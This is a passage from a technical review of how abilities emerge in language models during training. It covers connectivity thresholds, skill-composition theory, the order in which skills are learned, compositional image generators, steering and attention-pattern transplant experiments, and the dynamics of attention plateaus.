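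With a set E of entities and a set K of properties, there are |E| × |K| possible pairs. If training reveals pairs at random, a large cluster begins to form when the share revealed reaches about

p = 1 / √(|E| × |K|)

which corresponds to √(|E| × |K|) pairs. For example, 1,000 entities and 1,000 properties form a million possible pairs, and the threshold is only 1,000 of them, or 0.1 per cent. The standard theory of random graphs gives the following approximate figures.

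| Pairs seen | Items in the largest cluster | Possible pairs it connects |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1,100 | 18% | 3% |
| 1,500 | 58% | 34% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 94% | 88% |

A model that has seen 0.2 per cent of the pairs could thus infer most of the rest. The cluster starts to grow at a sharp threshold but then grows continuously, which is closer to the late start that Du and colleagues found on examination questions than to a jump.

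### The formal-language experiment

To test this idea, Lubana and colleagues invented a language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among 10 classes. An entity could in principle have any property of its class, but the training sentences paired it with only 15 per cent of them. They trained a small two-layer transformer on new random sentences at every step. The model wrote sentences freely in 80 per cent of the examples, put scrambled words in order in 10 per cent, and wrote sentences containing given words in the other 10 per cent.

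The model learned in three phases:

| Approximate training step | What the model learns | What happens to the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Grammar | More of the scrambled words end up in the right place |
| 1,000 | Which subjects and objects go with which verbs | Both narrower tasks improve suddenly soon afterwards |
| 10,000 | Which descriptions fit which entities | Scrambled descriptions begin to improve after a short delay |

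In the second phase, accuracy on verbs rose abruptly from almost zero to perfect. The share of valid descriptions had stayed a little above 10 per cent, which is what choosing a class at random would give. In the third phase it climbed more slowly, to between 30 and 35 per cent. According to the researchers, a model that had only memorised the pairs in its training data could not have scored more than 20 per cent, so this model must have accepted some valid pairs it had never seen.

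These results meet a stricter definition of emergence than a sudden rise in one score. Lubana and colleagues also require that several tasks improve at the same time, and that the improvement coincides with the model learning a structure the tasks share. However, this coincidence doesn't prove that learning the structure caused the improvement.

The formula gives a threshold of √(900 × 18,000), or about 4,000 pairs. Each training step used 128 sentences, about a quarter of them descriptions, so the model should have passed the threshold after about 130 steps. The third phase began at around step 10,000, nearly 80 times as many steps. The researchers test whether the start of the phase moves as predicted when the number of properties changes, and do not try to match the threshold's absolute value.

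The number of properties ranged from 14,800 to 38,800, a factor of 2.6. If the number of entities stays the same, the start of the third phase should be proportional to the square root of the number of properties.

| What the researchers measured | Exponent | Delay from the smallest to the largest language |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for descriptions | 0.5 | 1.6 times |
| Valid descriptions in free writing | About 0.5 | 1.6 times |
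| Unscrambling, 900 entities | About 1.5 | 4.2 times |
| Unscrambling, 1,800 entities | About 2 | 6.9 times |
| Choice of subjects and objects for verbs | 0 | None |

The match for descriptions also held with 1,800 entities and with 2 classes. The timing for verbs did not change, as expected if verbs depend on a separate structure. But the exponents for unscrambling are much too high, and the researchers cannot explain why. They suspect that the model also has to learn other mechanisms, which would mean that connection alone does not determine when the model can unscramble.

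Even the successful prediction is less certain than it looks, because the number of properties varied by a factor of only 2.6 and the researchers estimated most of the exponents by rescaling the curves until they lined up. The simple model also predicts only how the threshold moves, not where it is. In another calculation, the researchers assume that a pair must appear at least four times for a model to learn it. If a pair becomes a link only after four appearances, a rough estimate puts the threshold at about step 7,300, close to the observed 10,000. But the number of pairs with four appearances initially grows as the fourth power of training time, which raises the predicted exponent from 0.5 to almost 0.9, so the adjusted model no longer predicts how the threshold moves.

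### What connection predicts for sums and patterns

Connection doesn't explain well how a model learns sums. By linking 36 and 59 through shared contexts, a model could learn that both are numbers, but not that they add up to 95. For arithmetic, this version therefore predicts only when a model should begin to treat unfamiliar numbers like familiar ones. The unfamiliar numbers should become usable in large groups, and the data needed should grow with the square root of the number of possible pairs.

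Having enough linked data was clearly not sufficient for the network that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113. Its training data contained about 3,800 sums, 34 times the threshold of 113 pairs, yet the network solved new sums only after thousands of passes through the data. Lubana and colleagues point out that such networks see the same examples repeatedly, unlike theirs, so explanations from one setting may not apply to the other.

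Abstract patterns fit the hypothesis more naturally, because completing ABA with any tokens requires treating the tokens as interchangeable. If connection explains the ability, the rule should start to work for many tokens at about the same time, including tokens that never appeared in such a pattern during training. A larger vocabulary should delay this by an amount the researchers can calculate in advance.

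This version would be wrong if the rule spread from token to token one at a time, or if the threshold stayed the same when the number of tokens changed. It also predicts that the rule will fail for tokens with no links to the others. If a model applied the rule equally well to newly added tokens, it would have to be using something more general than a cluster of linked items.

### Skill combinations and falling loss

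In all three versions, an ability does not appear until some condition is met. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, start instead from the smooth fall in loss and derive how quickly the ability to combine skills should follow the ability to use them individually.

Their theory separates the loss into a part that no model can remove, because writers have a real choice of what to write next, and an excess that reflects the model's own errors. One published formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens is

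L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The constant 1.61 is the part of the loss that cannot be removed. Increasing both N and D tenfold roughly halves the other two terms, so errors can fall a lot even when the total loss changes little.

Arora and Goyal connect the excess loss to skills with an example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Any competent reader knows that "they" refers to the councilmen. A model that gives each group a probability of one half has an excess loss of 0.69 nats on the question of who feared violence.

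The derivation rests on three assumptions:

- Every piece of text needs k skills, drawn at random from a large set.
- A model's loss on simple comprehension questions about the text closely follows its excess loss.
- The excess falls with scale as the published formulas describe.

If the average loss on the questions is δ, the model can make serious mistakes on at most a share θ = 2δ of the texts. Because the skills are mixed at random, these mistakes cannot all fall on a large group of skills. At least a share 1 − α of the skills have an error rate of at most βθ, provided that

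H(θ) < kθ × D(βα ‖ α)

where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no event and D measures how far apart two probabilities are. For example, if a model makes mistakes on 10 per cent of texts and each text needs 8 skills, the formula guarantees that at least 80 per cent of the skills have an error rate below about 31 per cent. The guarantee is loose, but it holds wherever the mistakes occur.

Arora and Goyal extend the guarantee to combinations of skills by joining texts in pairs. Each pair uses twice as many skills and is twice as likely to contain a mistake. If scaling has halved the loss, this offsets the doubled chance of a mistake, and the guarantee for pairs of skills is the same as the earlier one for single skills. In this framework, a model ten times larger with ten times more data should therefore handle pairs of skills as well as the original handled single ones. After another tenfold increase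 in both, it should handle groups of four, and after a third, groups of eight.

Most of these combinations cannot have been in the training data. With 10,000 skills there are about 10³² ordered groups of eight, but a large model might train on 10¹³ tokens. A model that could handle even a tenth of the groups would therefore have to combine skills it had learned in other contexts.

The result looks like the opposite of a threshold, but it agrees with the formula q^k when each skill is already reliable.

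| Error rate per skill | Skills combined | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 90% |
| 5% | 2 | 90% |
| 2.5% | 4 | 90% |
| 1.25% | 8 | 90% |

A steep rise requires skills that start out unreliable. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence" because they regard improvement on most tasks as gradual. Their theorem applies only once the loss has fallen below a certain level, but this is not evidence that a model learns nothing before then.

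The second assumption is the hardest to check. Arora and Goyal show that some question exists whose error rate is tied to the excess loss at any point in a text, but they admit that the questions in their proof are rather artificial. The theory also doesn't identify the skills or explain how a model combines them. If a model gets a text wrong, the calculation counts the mistake against every skill the text needs, even if only one of them failed.

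Written sums fit the first assumption badly, because each sum needs much the same parts rather than a random selection. If the theory still applies, a model that performs single operations well should perform two in sequence about as well after a tenfold increase in parameters and data. For abstract rules, the theory predicts that a model that has learned a rule and a set of words separately will usually be able to combine them, even if it hasn't seen most of the combinations.

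A single failure, such as GPT-NeoX-20B's poor results on problems with three numbers, would not refute either prediction, because the guarantee covers most combinations of skills but not any particular one. To count against the theory, performance would have to remain poor across a broad sample of combinations after the individual skills had become reliable and the loss had fallen by the required factor.

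### Why a good fit to an S-curve is not enough

Some researchers argue for thresholds from the shape of the performance curve. *Phase-Transitional Scaling* (2025) describes certain abilities as phase transitions and fits each with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve in which one number sets the threshold's position and another sets its sharpness. The sigmoid was the right form in 47 of 48 comparisons across 12 abilities. It also predicted new results four times as accurately as a power law did.

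This may make the sigmoid useful for forecasting, but it is weak evidence about the mechanism. The same paper connects its curve to three theories: percolation among internal representations, random fluctuations that push training over a barrier, and a theory from physics in which each part responds to the average of all the others. If all three can produce the curve, it can't be used to tell which is correct.

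The formula for missing parts can produce almost the same shape. Suppose an ability needs five parts, and the chance that a model has each one rises along a sigmoid with model size. The table compares the chance of having all five with a single sigmoid chosen to resemble it.

| Model size, in equal steps | All five parts present | Single sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 7.6% |
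| 3 | 20.9% | 23.2% |
| 4 | 53.0% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 78.4% | 80.3% |
| 6 | 91.3% | 93.7% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 98.2% |

The two never differ by more than 5 points, about the sampling error of a 100-question test when a model gets half the questions right. The middle column would also be the same if no part were missing and each answer had five tokens, all with the same rising chance of being correct.

Other processes can also produce a flat stretch followed by a rise. In Wu and Lo's account, opposite trends on easy and hard questions cancel out until both groups improve. Zhao, Saphra and Kakade (2024) propose in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* that breakthroughs come from random variation.

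Sudden changes in other measurements have the same limitation. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong et al., 2025) finds that several statistics of a model's output, including its vocabulary and word lengths, change abruptly when the model moves from producing random fragments to producing real words. Simultaneous changes in several statistics are better evidence of a real transition than a change in one test score, but they do not show which internal part, if any, the model had been missing.

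Besides the shape of the curve, *Phase-Transitional Scaling* reports that the complexity of the data accounts for most of the variation in where the threshold lies (R² = 0.89). But all three versions could explain a later threshold for more complex data, which might require more room, more parts or more links. Lubana and colleagues' exponent of 0.5 is more informative, despite its problems, because it follows from one proposed mechanism and could have turned out wrong, as it did for unscrambling.

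## Whether abilities wait for their component skills

The conceptual-threshold hypothesis implies that no composite skill should appear before its component skills. Researchers can build composite tasks out of simple ones and record when during training a model learns each one, which tests the hypothesis more directly than the shape of a curve does.

### The order in which skills appear

Liu, Sun and colleagues ran this test in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), using 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together.

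| Task | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Form the gerund | run | running |
| Form the gerund, then capitalise | run | RUNNING |
| Translate from Spanish | hola | hello |
| Translate from Spanish, then reverse | hola | olleh |
| Translate into French, then give the first letter | hello | b |

The models have between 410 million and 13 billion parameters and come from four families, OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia, whose developers published checkpoints from training. A skill counts as having emerged at the first checkpoint where exact-match accuracy passes a fixed threshold, 80 per cent in the main comparison.

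The models learned copying first, followed by simple operations on letters, finding facts in a passage and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Logic and simple world knowledge came next, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. Liu and colleagues compared models using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two models learn the tasks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and never fell below 0.64. Two LLM360 models had a correlation of 0.87, although one's training mixture was oriented towards code and the other's towards ordinary language.

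Some of this agreement comes from tasks the models never learned, not from the timing of learning. The researchers ranked all of a model's unlearned tasks as tied for last, so two models that fail at the same tasks agree on the rank of those tasks.

### Composite tasks that came before their parts

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite skill emerged no earlier than its two component skills. It came before one of them in 19 cases and before both in three. The paper does not explain how 38 composite tasks give 76 cases. If the three skills emerged in random order, the composite would come last a third of the time and first a third of the time. The observed shares are 71 and 4 per cent, so the order is clearly not random.

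All three cases in which the composite came first involve giving a first letter. Liu and colleagues don't explain this order, but their examples suggest that a model might handle single words before it handles sentences. The component test uses a sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composite tasks use a single word. The first letter of a translation is also easier to get right than the translation itself, because a model that knows only that the French word begins with b will get the composite task right and fail the component test.

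Other mismatches favour the hypothesis. The component test for capitalising uses single letters, but "RUNNING" requires capitalising a whole word, so the component is easier than the step it stands for. Of the 38 composite tasks, 14 involve reversing a word, and accuracy on these usually stayed at zero throughout training. A composite skill that never emerges can't emerge before its parts, so it counts in favour of the hypothesis without showing that the model ever combined anything. A composite skill that emerges at the same checkpoint as its components also counts in favour.

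The 80 per cent threshold would also tend to make composite skills appear last, even in a model that could always combine its skills, because two independent steps must each reach about 89 per cent before the chain passes 80. Comparing the composite score at each checkpoint with the product of the component scores would be more informative. A composite score well below the product would mean that the model has the component skills but cannot yet combine them reliably.

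### Timing or difficulty

The shared order depends on how one defines emergence. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison, this time with 36 pairs of models and thresholds relative to each model's best score on a task.

| A skill has emerged when accuracy reaches | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Half of the model's own best | 0.53 | 0.09 |
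| 80% of the model's own best | 0.50 | 0.08 |

They point out that a weak model can pass a relative threshold without being any good at the task, since a model whose best score is 10 per cent passes the halfway mark at 5 per cent. This is a fair objection to relative thresholds, but the drop also fits a simpler explanation, that the same tasks are difficult for all the models. An easy task reaches 80 per cent sooner than a difficult one even if both start to improve at the same time. When a skill reaches a fixed threshold therefore depends on both when it begins to develop and how quickly it improves, and only the starting point bears directly on whether the skill was waiting for something.

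The measurements are also coarse. The researchers sampled about 20 checkpoints per model from up to the first trillion tokens of training. They give the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, although 20 checkpoints over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. The period in which induction heads formed in Olsson and colleagues' models would fit between two of these checkpoints. The arithmetic tests are short, with 10 questions for basic sums and 20 for each type of multi-step problem. One lucky answer adds 5 or 10 percentage points and can change the checkpoint at which a skill appears to emerge.

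Liu and colleagues show that multi-step arithmetic comes late, but they did not test whether this is because the model first has to master single steps. They class multi-step problems, such as "3 + 4, then multiply by 2", as simple tasks, and their 38 composite tasks combine only translation, word forms and operations on letters.

### Predicting a learning curve from similar tasks

The same study found that tasks with similar internal representations have similar learning curves. For each task, the researchers averaged the model's activations at the last position of the prompt, using only prompts it answered correctly. For most models this average came from the residual stream, and for one it came from selected attention heads, which makes it a function vector. They then left out one composite task at a time and predicted its curve from the others:

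predicted accuracy at step t = w₁a₁(t) + w₂a₂(t) + …

Here aᵢ(t) is the accuracy on task i at step t, and the weights wᵢ depend on how close the tasks' vectors are to one another and to that of the missing task. The average R² over 26 composite tasks ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models. Among the best predictions were those for translating French into English and capitalising the result, where the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model had an R² of 0.99 and an average error of under 2 percentage points. In the reverse direction, English to French, R² was only 0.51.

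R² here is a squared correlation, so a predicted curve with the right shape but half the height still gets a perfect score. Most learning curves rise, so a plain average of the other tasks' curves might also correlate well with the missing one, but the researchers don't report that comparison. The method also requires a model that already answers some of the prompts correctly, so it can reconstruct how an ability developed but cannot forecast one that is still absent.

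The result most relevant to the hypothesis comes from predicting composite tasks using only simple ones. The average error rose from about 10 to 24 percentage points, while R² fell much less and even rose for two models. Predictions from simple tasks therefore match the shape of a composite task's curve fairly well but often get its level wrong. Liu and colleagues conclude that composite tasks share something that their components do not capture. If so, a list of component skills leaves out at least whatever the model needs to combine them.

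### Moving the order by intervention

None of this shows that one skill causes another to appear. To show that, researchers have to change what a model learns first. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) did this in *Logic Before Language*, with a model of 254 million parameters and 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks. They first trained the model to predict the next step of a derivation, using 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic. They then discarded the vectors for the logical symbols, kept the attention and MLP layers, and trained the model on about 100 billion tokens of web text.

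This model averaged 87.4 per cent on the 17 tasks at the end of training, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model trained only on text. It reportedly reached 80 per cent with 36 billion fewer tokens than the text-only model. But the text-only model finished below 80 per cent, so it could have stayed above that level only briefly, if at all, and the final scores are the safer comparison. Practice on sorting and combining sets gave no benefit (76.8 per cent), and practice on matching brackets gave a small one (80.3 per cent).

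The formal logic contained no English words, so whatever carried over was more general than the tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that derivations teach a model to keep track of variables and relations, which would be a component that many skills share. However, they have not identified such a component inside the model, and a generally better starting point would produce the same scores. Lower loss does not fully explain the results, because models trained first on brackets predicted ordinary text as well as models trained first on logic, yet their task scores differed by 7 points. This is a small exception to Du and colleagues' finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities.

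### Composition in a model with known parts

Researchers have more control over image generators trained on simple shapes, because they can specify every property and leave chosen combinations out of the training data. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture. A three-digit code specified whether the shape should be a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. They trained the model on large red circles and on three other classes that each changed one property, leaving out the remaining four combinations.

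The model learned the new combinations in order of their distance from the training images. It could draw rough shapes and sizes by the fourth epoch, but almost everything it drew was red until the tenth. Around epoch 20, it began to use blue correctly in new combinations that changed two properties. Small blue triangles, which change all three, appeared suddenly around epoch 40.

Okawa and colleagues used three probes to estimate the probabilities that each image's shape, colour and size were right, then multiplied them to score the image. The ability jumped by this score but rose smoothly by an additive score, which gives partial credit for each property. Multiplication therefore explains part of the jump, much as exact-match scoring does for sums. Colour also contributed, because the separate scores show that it stayed poor for this combination until late in training, well after shape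 and size had improved.

To explain the pattern, the researchers suppose that a model has a fixed chance p of learning each part at every step and never forgets one. The chance of having all n parts after t steps is then

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

which is the conjunction formula q^k with a chance per part that grows over time. With p = 0.1, the number of steps needed for an even chance of having every part is as follows.

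| Parts needed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 7 | 12 | 18 | 24 |

Each doubling of the number of parts adds only about six steps, so a model that keeps learning parts should gain many combinations in a short time.

The formula assumes that as soon as a model learns a part, it can use that part everywhere, and the experiment does not quite support this. By epoch 20 the model could make some new combinations blue, but it took another 20 epochs to do the same for small triangles. A version of the hypothesis that treats each part, such as changing colour, as either present or absent does not predict this delay.

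Seeing every property in training was not enough either. In another experiment, one digit of the code took its second value only in training pictures of small blue triangles. The model learned to associate that value with small triangles, and drew one even when the rest of the code specified a circle. Further training on missing combinations did not fix this, and sometimes overwrote what the model had already learned.

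### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, tested whether a model that draws the wrong picture is unable to draw the right one. They trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked each checkpoint for small blue circles in three ways. They used the ordinary description, added the vector for "blue" to the model's internal activations (*latent intervention*), or described the colour as a stronger blue than usual (*overprompting*), for example by changing its red, green and blue values from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7.

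With ordinary descriptions, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles after about 8,000 steps and others never did. With either of the other methods, all five runs did so from about 6,000 steps, and no method worked before then.

A patching experiment partly answers the objection that the extra push towards blue supplies what the model lacks. The researchers started with a finished model that responded to ordinary descriptions. They took its component for converting descriptions into vectors and put it into earlier checkpoints of the same run. Those checkpoints then drew small blue circles without exaggerated colour, from about the same point in training as with the extra push. The rest of the network was evidently ready by then, but the model still had to learn to connect the description to its internal representation of colour and size.

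The gap may never close. When Park and colleagues trained a model on photographs of celebrities, latent interventions could make it produce a woman in a hat after about 500,000 steps, but the ordinary description still could not after 2 million. Ambiguous training descriptions had a similar effect on the simple shapes. When the word "red" was removed from half the descriptions of red triangles, overprompting produced blue triangles after about 1,000 steps, but ordinary descriptions still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

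Park and colleagues describe the difference with two terms from cognitive science. *Competence* is having an ability, and *performance* is using it in a particular situation. A bilingual person, for example, may use only one language until somebody asks for the other. For composite skills, it helps to divide competence into having the component skills and being able to combine them.

| What the model can do | Test in the image generator | Test in a language model |
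|---|---|---|
| Use each part | Ask for large blue and small red circles | Ask for each step separately |
| Combine the parts | Ask for small blue circles while steering or patching | Ask for the whole chain while steering, or after a little fine-tuning |
| Combine them when asked | Ask for small blue circles in the ordinary way | Ask for the whole chain in the ordinary way |

Each row needs its own measurement. An ordinary test score could rise suddenly because the model gained the last component skill, learned to combine skills it already had, or began to respond to a request it could in principle have met earlier. The conjunction version of the hypothesis describes only the first case.

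### What carries over to language models

Language models can have component skills without combining them. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on pairs of six skills. When given the correct result of the first step, the models performed five of the six skills almost perfectly as the second step. When a single request called for both steps, far fewer outputs included the second.

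| Model size | First skill applied | Second skill applied |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 58.6% | 21.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 60.1% | 12.1% |
| 7 billion | 71.5% | 10.1% |

The larger models applied the second skill less often. It is unclear whether they couldn't combine the skills or failed to respond to the request. Adding "then" between the two parts of the request helped by only 2 or 3 points. But putting neutral text after a request for one skill reduced that skill's use by 30 points in the middle-sized model. This suggests that the wording of the request accounts for some of the failures.

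*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gives a reason why having the separate skills may not be enough for a model to carry out a composite task from examples in the prompt. The model also has to recognise that the task is composite and match each skill to the right step.

Language models can also have an ability without showing it, as GPT-J's improvement at addition after two solved sums suggests. Abilities that appear only after fine-tuning are weaker evidence of this than Park and colleagues' steering, because fine-tuning may teach the model to combine the component skills.

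The order that Park and colleagues observed may not hold in language models. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order in Crystal, one of the language models that Liu and colleagues also studied. Prompts could make Crystal write angrily before steering could, that is, before adding a vector to its activations had the same effect. Steering towards anger worked only after about 68 per cent of training. Fear also became steerable fairly early, while sadness, surprise and disgust took longer and responded more weakly. Steering works only if the model represents the concept along a roughly consistent direction. A model can apparently use a concept before it does this, so it may have an ability even when steering fails. The comparison with Park and colleagues' result is limited because small blue circles are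 a new combination of two concepts, and anger is only one.

The image generators are also easier to study than language models. Their descriptions enter through a separate component, which researchers can replace without changing the rest. A language model processes its prompt and computes its answer in the same layers, so the two are harder to separate. The researchers also chose the parts of the image task, so they could be certain which combinations were new. For sums, there is still no agreement on what the parts are, and the training text contains many combinations of them. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their findings directly to large models and present them as hypotheses to test.

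One such test for arithmetic would adapt the patching experiment. Researchers could take a checkpoint that cannot yet add, give it the number vectors from the end of the same training run, and see whether it can add without further training. If it could, the later layers would already have been able to add, and the model would have lacked only a usable code for numbers.

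## What changes inside a model when an ability appears, and how far the timing is chance

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar transplant with attention patterns instead of number vectors. They took pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, one from just before a model could do a task and one from just after. Copying the later checkpoint's attention patterns into the earlier one recovered most of the ability.

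### The jump between two checkpoints

The tests used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds of each size. Each test had a single prompt. The copying prompt contained the same string twice, but the second copy lacked its last token, which the model had to supply. The other tests were repeating a word that the tokeniser splits in two ("atten" and "tion"), continuing a numbered list, and working out that the person to whom John gives something is Mary. A model counted as having an ability from the first checkpoint at which it gave the correct next token the highest probability.

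Some of the smallest models never learned to copy, but at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, the models trained from all ten random seeds did. Larger models learned earlier on average, but models of the same size learned at very different points in training depending on the seed. The sentence about John and Mary was harder, and most models with around 124 million parameters still failed it.

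Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain this, because the measure is continuous and the answer is one token. But the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and a Pythia model trains on about 2 billion tokens between them. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the entire rise of in-context learning took only slightly more tokens than that. A change that looks instantaneous in Pythia could therefore have taken hundreds of steps.

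To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded one head's attention pattern. They then ran the prompt through the earlier checkpoint with that head's attention fixed to the recorded pattern. Everything else, including the values the head copies, came from the earlier checkpoint. After testing every head separately, they patched the most effective ones together, up to 16 at a time, and the probability of the correct token rose as they added heads. For copying, the effective heads included the two parts of the induction circuit, a previous-token head and a head that attends to the token to be copied.

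This is causal evidence that the earlier checkpoint could already do the rest of the task, but it is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt and report no comparison with 16 other heads. Copying is also nearly all a matter of finding the right token, so a pattern that points to that token nearly supplies the answer.

The heads also vary from prompt to prompt. The researchers compared two copying prompts in seven of the 410-million-parameter models. The two lists of 16 heads shared six heads on average, with a range from two to ten. Random lists would share one or two. The ability to copy also appeared at different times for different prompts. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that recognising when to copy develops separately from the copying itself. A test that averages over many prompts could then improve gradually even though performance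 on each prompt jumps.

### Why the right pattern takes so long to find

Nobody knows the correct attention pattern for ordinary text, so the researchers also trained small transformers on two artificial tasks where they knew it.

In the first task, the model reads a row of 16 random bits and has to write a second row. Each bit of the second row depends on three particular bits of the first, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. For example, if the fifth output depends on inputs 2, 7 and 11, and these are 1, 0 and 1, the output is 0. The model has to discover which three inputs matter for each output. Its loss fell in sudden steps, and at each step the model had found the inputs for one more output. The order in which it learned the outputs depended on the random seed.

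The researchers also varied the length of the row and the number of relevant bits. The models could learn every version with 8 bits, but with 32 bits they learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on only one bit or on all of them. The difficulty roughly follows the number of possible sets of relevant bits. There are 70 ways to pick 4 bits out of 8, but about 600 million ways to pick 16 out of 32.

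The second task uses cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells that change by a fixed rule. Each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, and the model has to work out from earlier rows which of 256 rules applies. The plateau before the model made any progress grew with the length of the row, even though longer rows do not make the rules any harder. With 512 cells, the model made no progress within the 10,000 steps of training. Changing the number of rules or colours mostly did not change the plateau.

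The researchers then used a method from Gopalani and Hu's *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), adding a constant to the attention scores of the right positions so that every head gave them more weight from the start. With this bias, the plateau for the cellular automata shrank to about 100 steps, whatever the length of the row, and the models learned the task with bits almost at once. Gopalani and Hu also found that attention moves towards the right pattern during the plateau, before the change is visible in the loss. A model can therefore make progress while its score stays flat, as Nanda and colleagues' network did.

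More attention heads helped with both tasks, which Baherwani and colleagues attribute to each head searching for a pattern independently. More layers made the task with bits harder, and models with 8 or 12 layers could not learn it. If the search explanation is right, larger models may learn an ability sooner because they have more attempts to find the pattern. Under the capacity version of the conceptual-threshold hypothesis, the reason would instead be that they have more room for the procedure.

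It is unclear how far these findings apply to large models. All the language models had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and the tasks were elementary. None of the tasks was an arithmetic problem, although continuing a numbered list comes close. In the artificial tasks, the correct place to attend depends only on position, whereas an induction head has to look for a matching token.

### Two parts that speed each other up

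A slow search does not have to end in a jump. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, explain why it does, using a model simple enough to analyse with equations. Its input is a series of T random vectors, each with d numbers, and the correct answer is a fixed transformation of the last vector. The model computes

output = W × (weighted average of the T vectors)

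and has to learn both the transformation W and which vector should get the weight. It starts with W at zero and a weight of 1/T on each vector. While W is zero, moving attention changes nothing in the output, so training gives the model no reason to move it. While attention is spread evenly, the relevant vector makes up only 1/T of the average, so W improves very slowly.

Let w be the progress on W, and let a be the lead of the right position over the others in the attention scores. Near the start of training,

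rate of change of w = (1 + a) / (√d × T)

rate of change of a = w / (√d × T)

Each quantity makes the other grow faster. If s is the training time divided by √d × T, the solution is w = sinh(s) and a = cosh(s) − 1. Both grow exponentially once s is large.

| s | Progress on the transformation, w | Lead in the attention scores, a | Attention to the right position, compared with any other |
|---|---|---|---|
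| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 1.005 times |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.54 | 1.7 times |
| 1.5 | 2.13 | 1.35 | 3.9 times |

The transformation improves first, followed by attention. Each then speeds up the other's improvement, and the loss falls sharply. Because time enters only through s, doubling the context length T or quadrupling d roughly doubles the length of the plateau. In simulations of the simple model, the plateau grew as T^0.99 × d^0.49, almost exactly as predicted. In an ordinary two-layer transformer, it still grew with both T and d, but the exponents were 0.80 and 1.29, so the theory predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

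Zucchet and colleagues also tested a recall task that models usually solve with an induction head. The prompt lists pairs of tokens and then repeats the first token of one pair, and the model must supply that token's partner. When the number of pairs doubled, the ability took nearly five times as long to appear. The task requires two attention patterns in different layers, and the model learned both in a single jump. Repeating the relevant pair in the training prompts made the jump happen up to four times sooner.

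In the simple model, both parts exist in a weak form from the first steps of training, but each is nearly useless until the other improves. Performance therefore stays near the floor and then rises sharply, as the conceptual-threshold hypothesis predicts, even though no part was ever missing. The theory is about training time, not model size. Zucchet and colleagues point out that most plots of emergence in large models use total computation, which combines the two, so it is uncertain whether those jumps have the same cause.

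### Whether a missing pattern is a missing concept

Baherwani and colleagues' results fit the premises of the hypothesis fairly well. An attention pattern is a definite internal part that training adds. The model fails without it, and supplying it largely restores the ability. This is the closest that work on trained language models has come to testing the causal premise the way Olsson and colleagues did in their experiment with mixed keys.

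Calling the pattern a concept is harder to justify, because it specifies only where the information is, not what to do with it. In the cellular automata, the knowledge the model needed was in the rules, and having more rules did not lengthen the plateau. A concept should also apply across many cases, but the researchers transplanted a pattern already computed for one prompt. They did not transplant the weights that compute the queries and keys, which would produce the pattern for a new prompt. Transplanting those weights and testing other prompts would show whether the later checkpoint had gained something general.

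The hypothesis refers to "concepts or parts", a phrase broad enough to include attention patterns. But including them weakens the idea that a model gets closer to an ability by accumulating relevant concepts, because a model could have all of those concepts and still fail if its attention heads attend to the wrong tokens.

Addition is a good case for telling these possibilities apart. In GPT-J, attention heads carry both numbers to the last position, where MLP layers add them. If an early Pythia checkpoint scored zero on sums but succeeded when given a later checkpoint's attention patterns, it would have lacked only the attention patterns that move the numbers into place. If it still failed, the cause would more likely be the way it represents numbers or the layers that add them. The distinction matters less for ABA patterns. A symbol abstraction head works by attending to the matching item,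 so finding where to attend is a large part of the abstraction.

### Runs that differ only in their seed

Published scaling curves usually show one training run per model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models to see what cannot be learned from a single run. They report the results in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, an expanded version of *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*.

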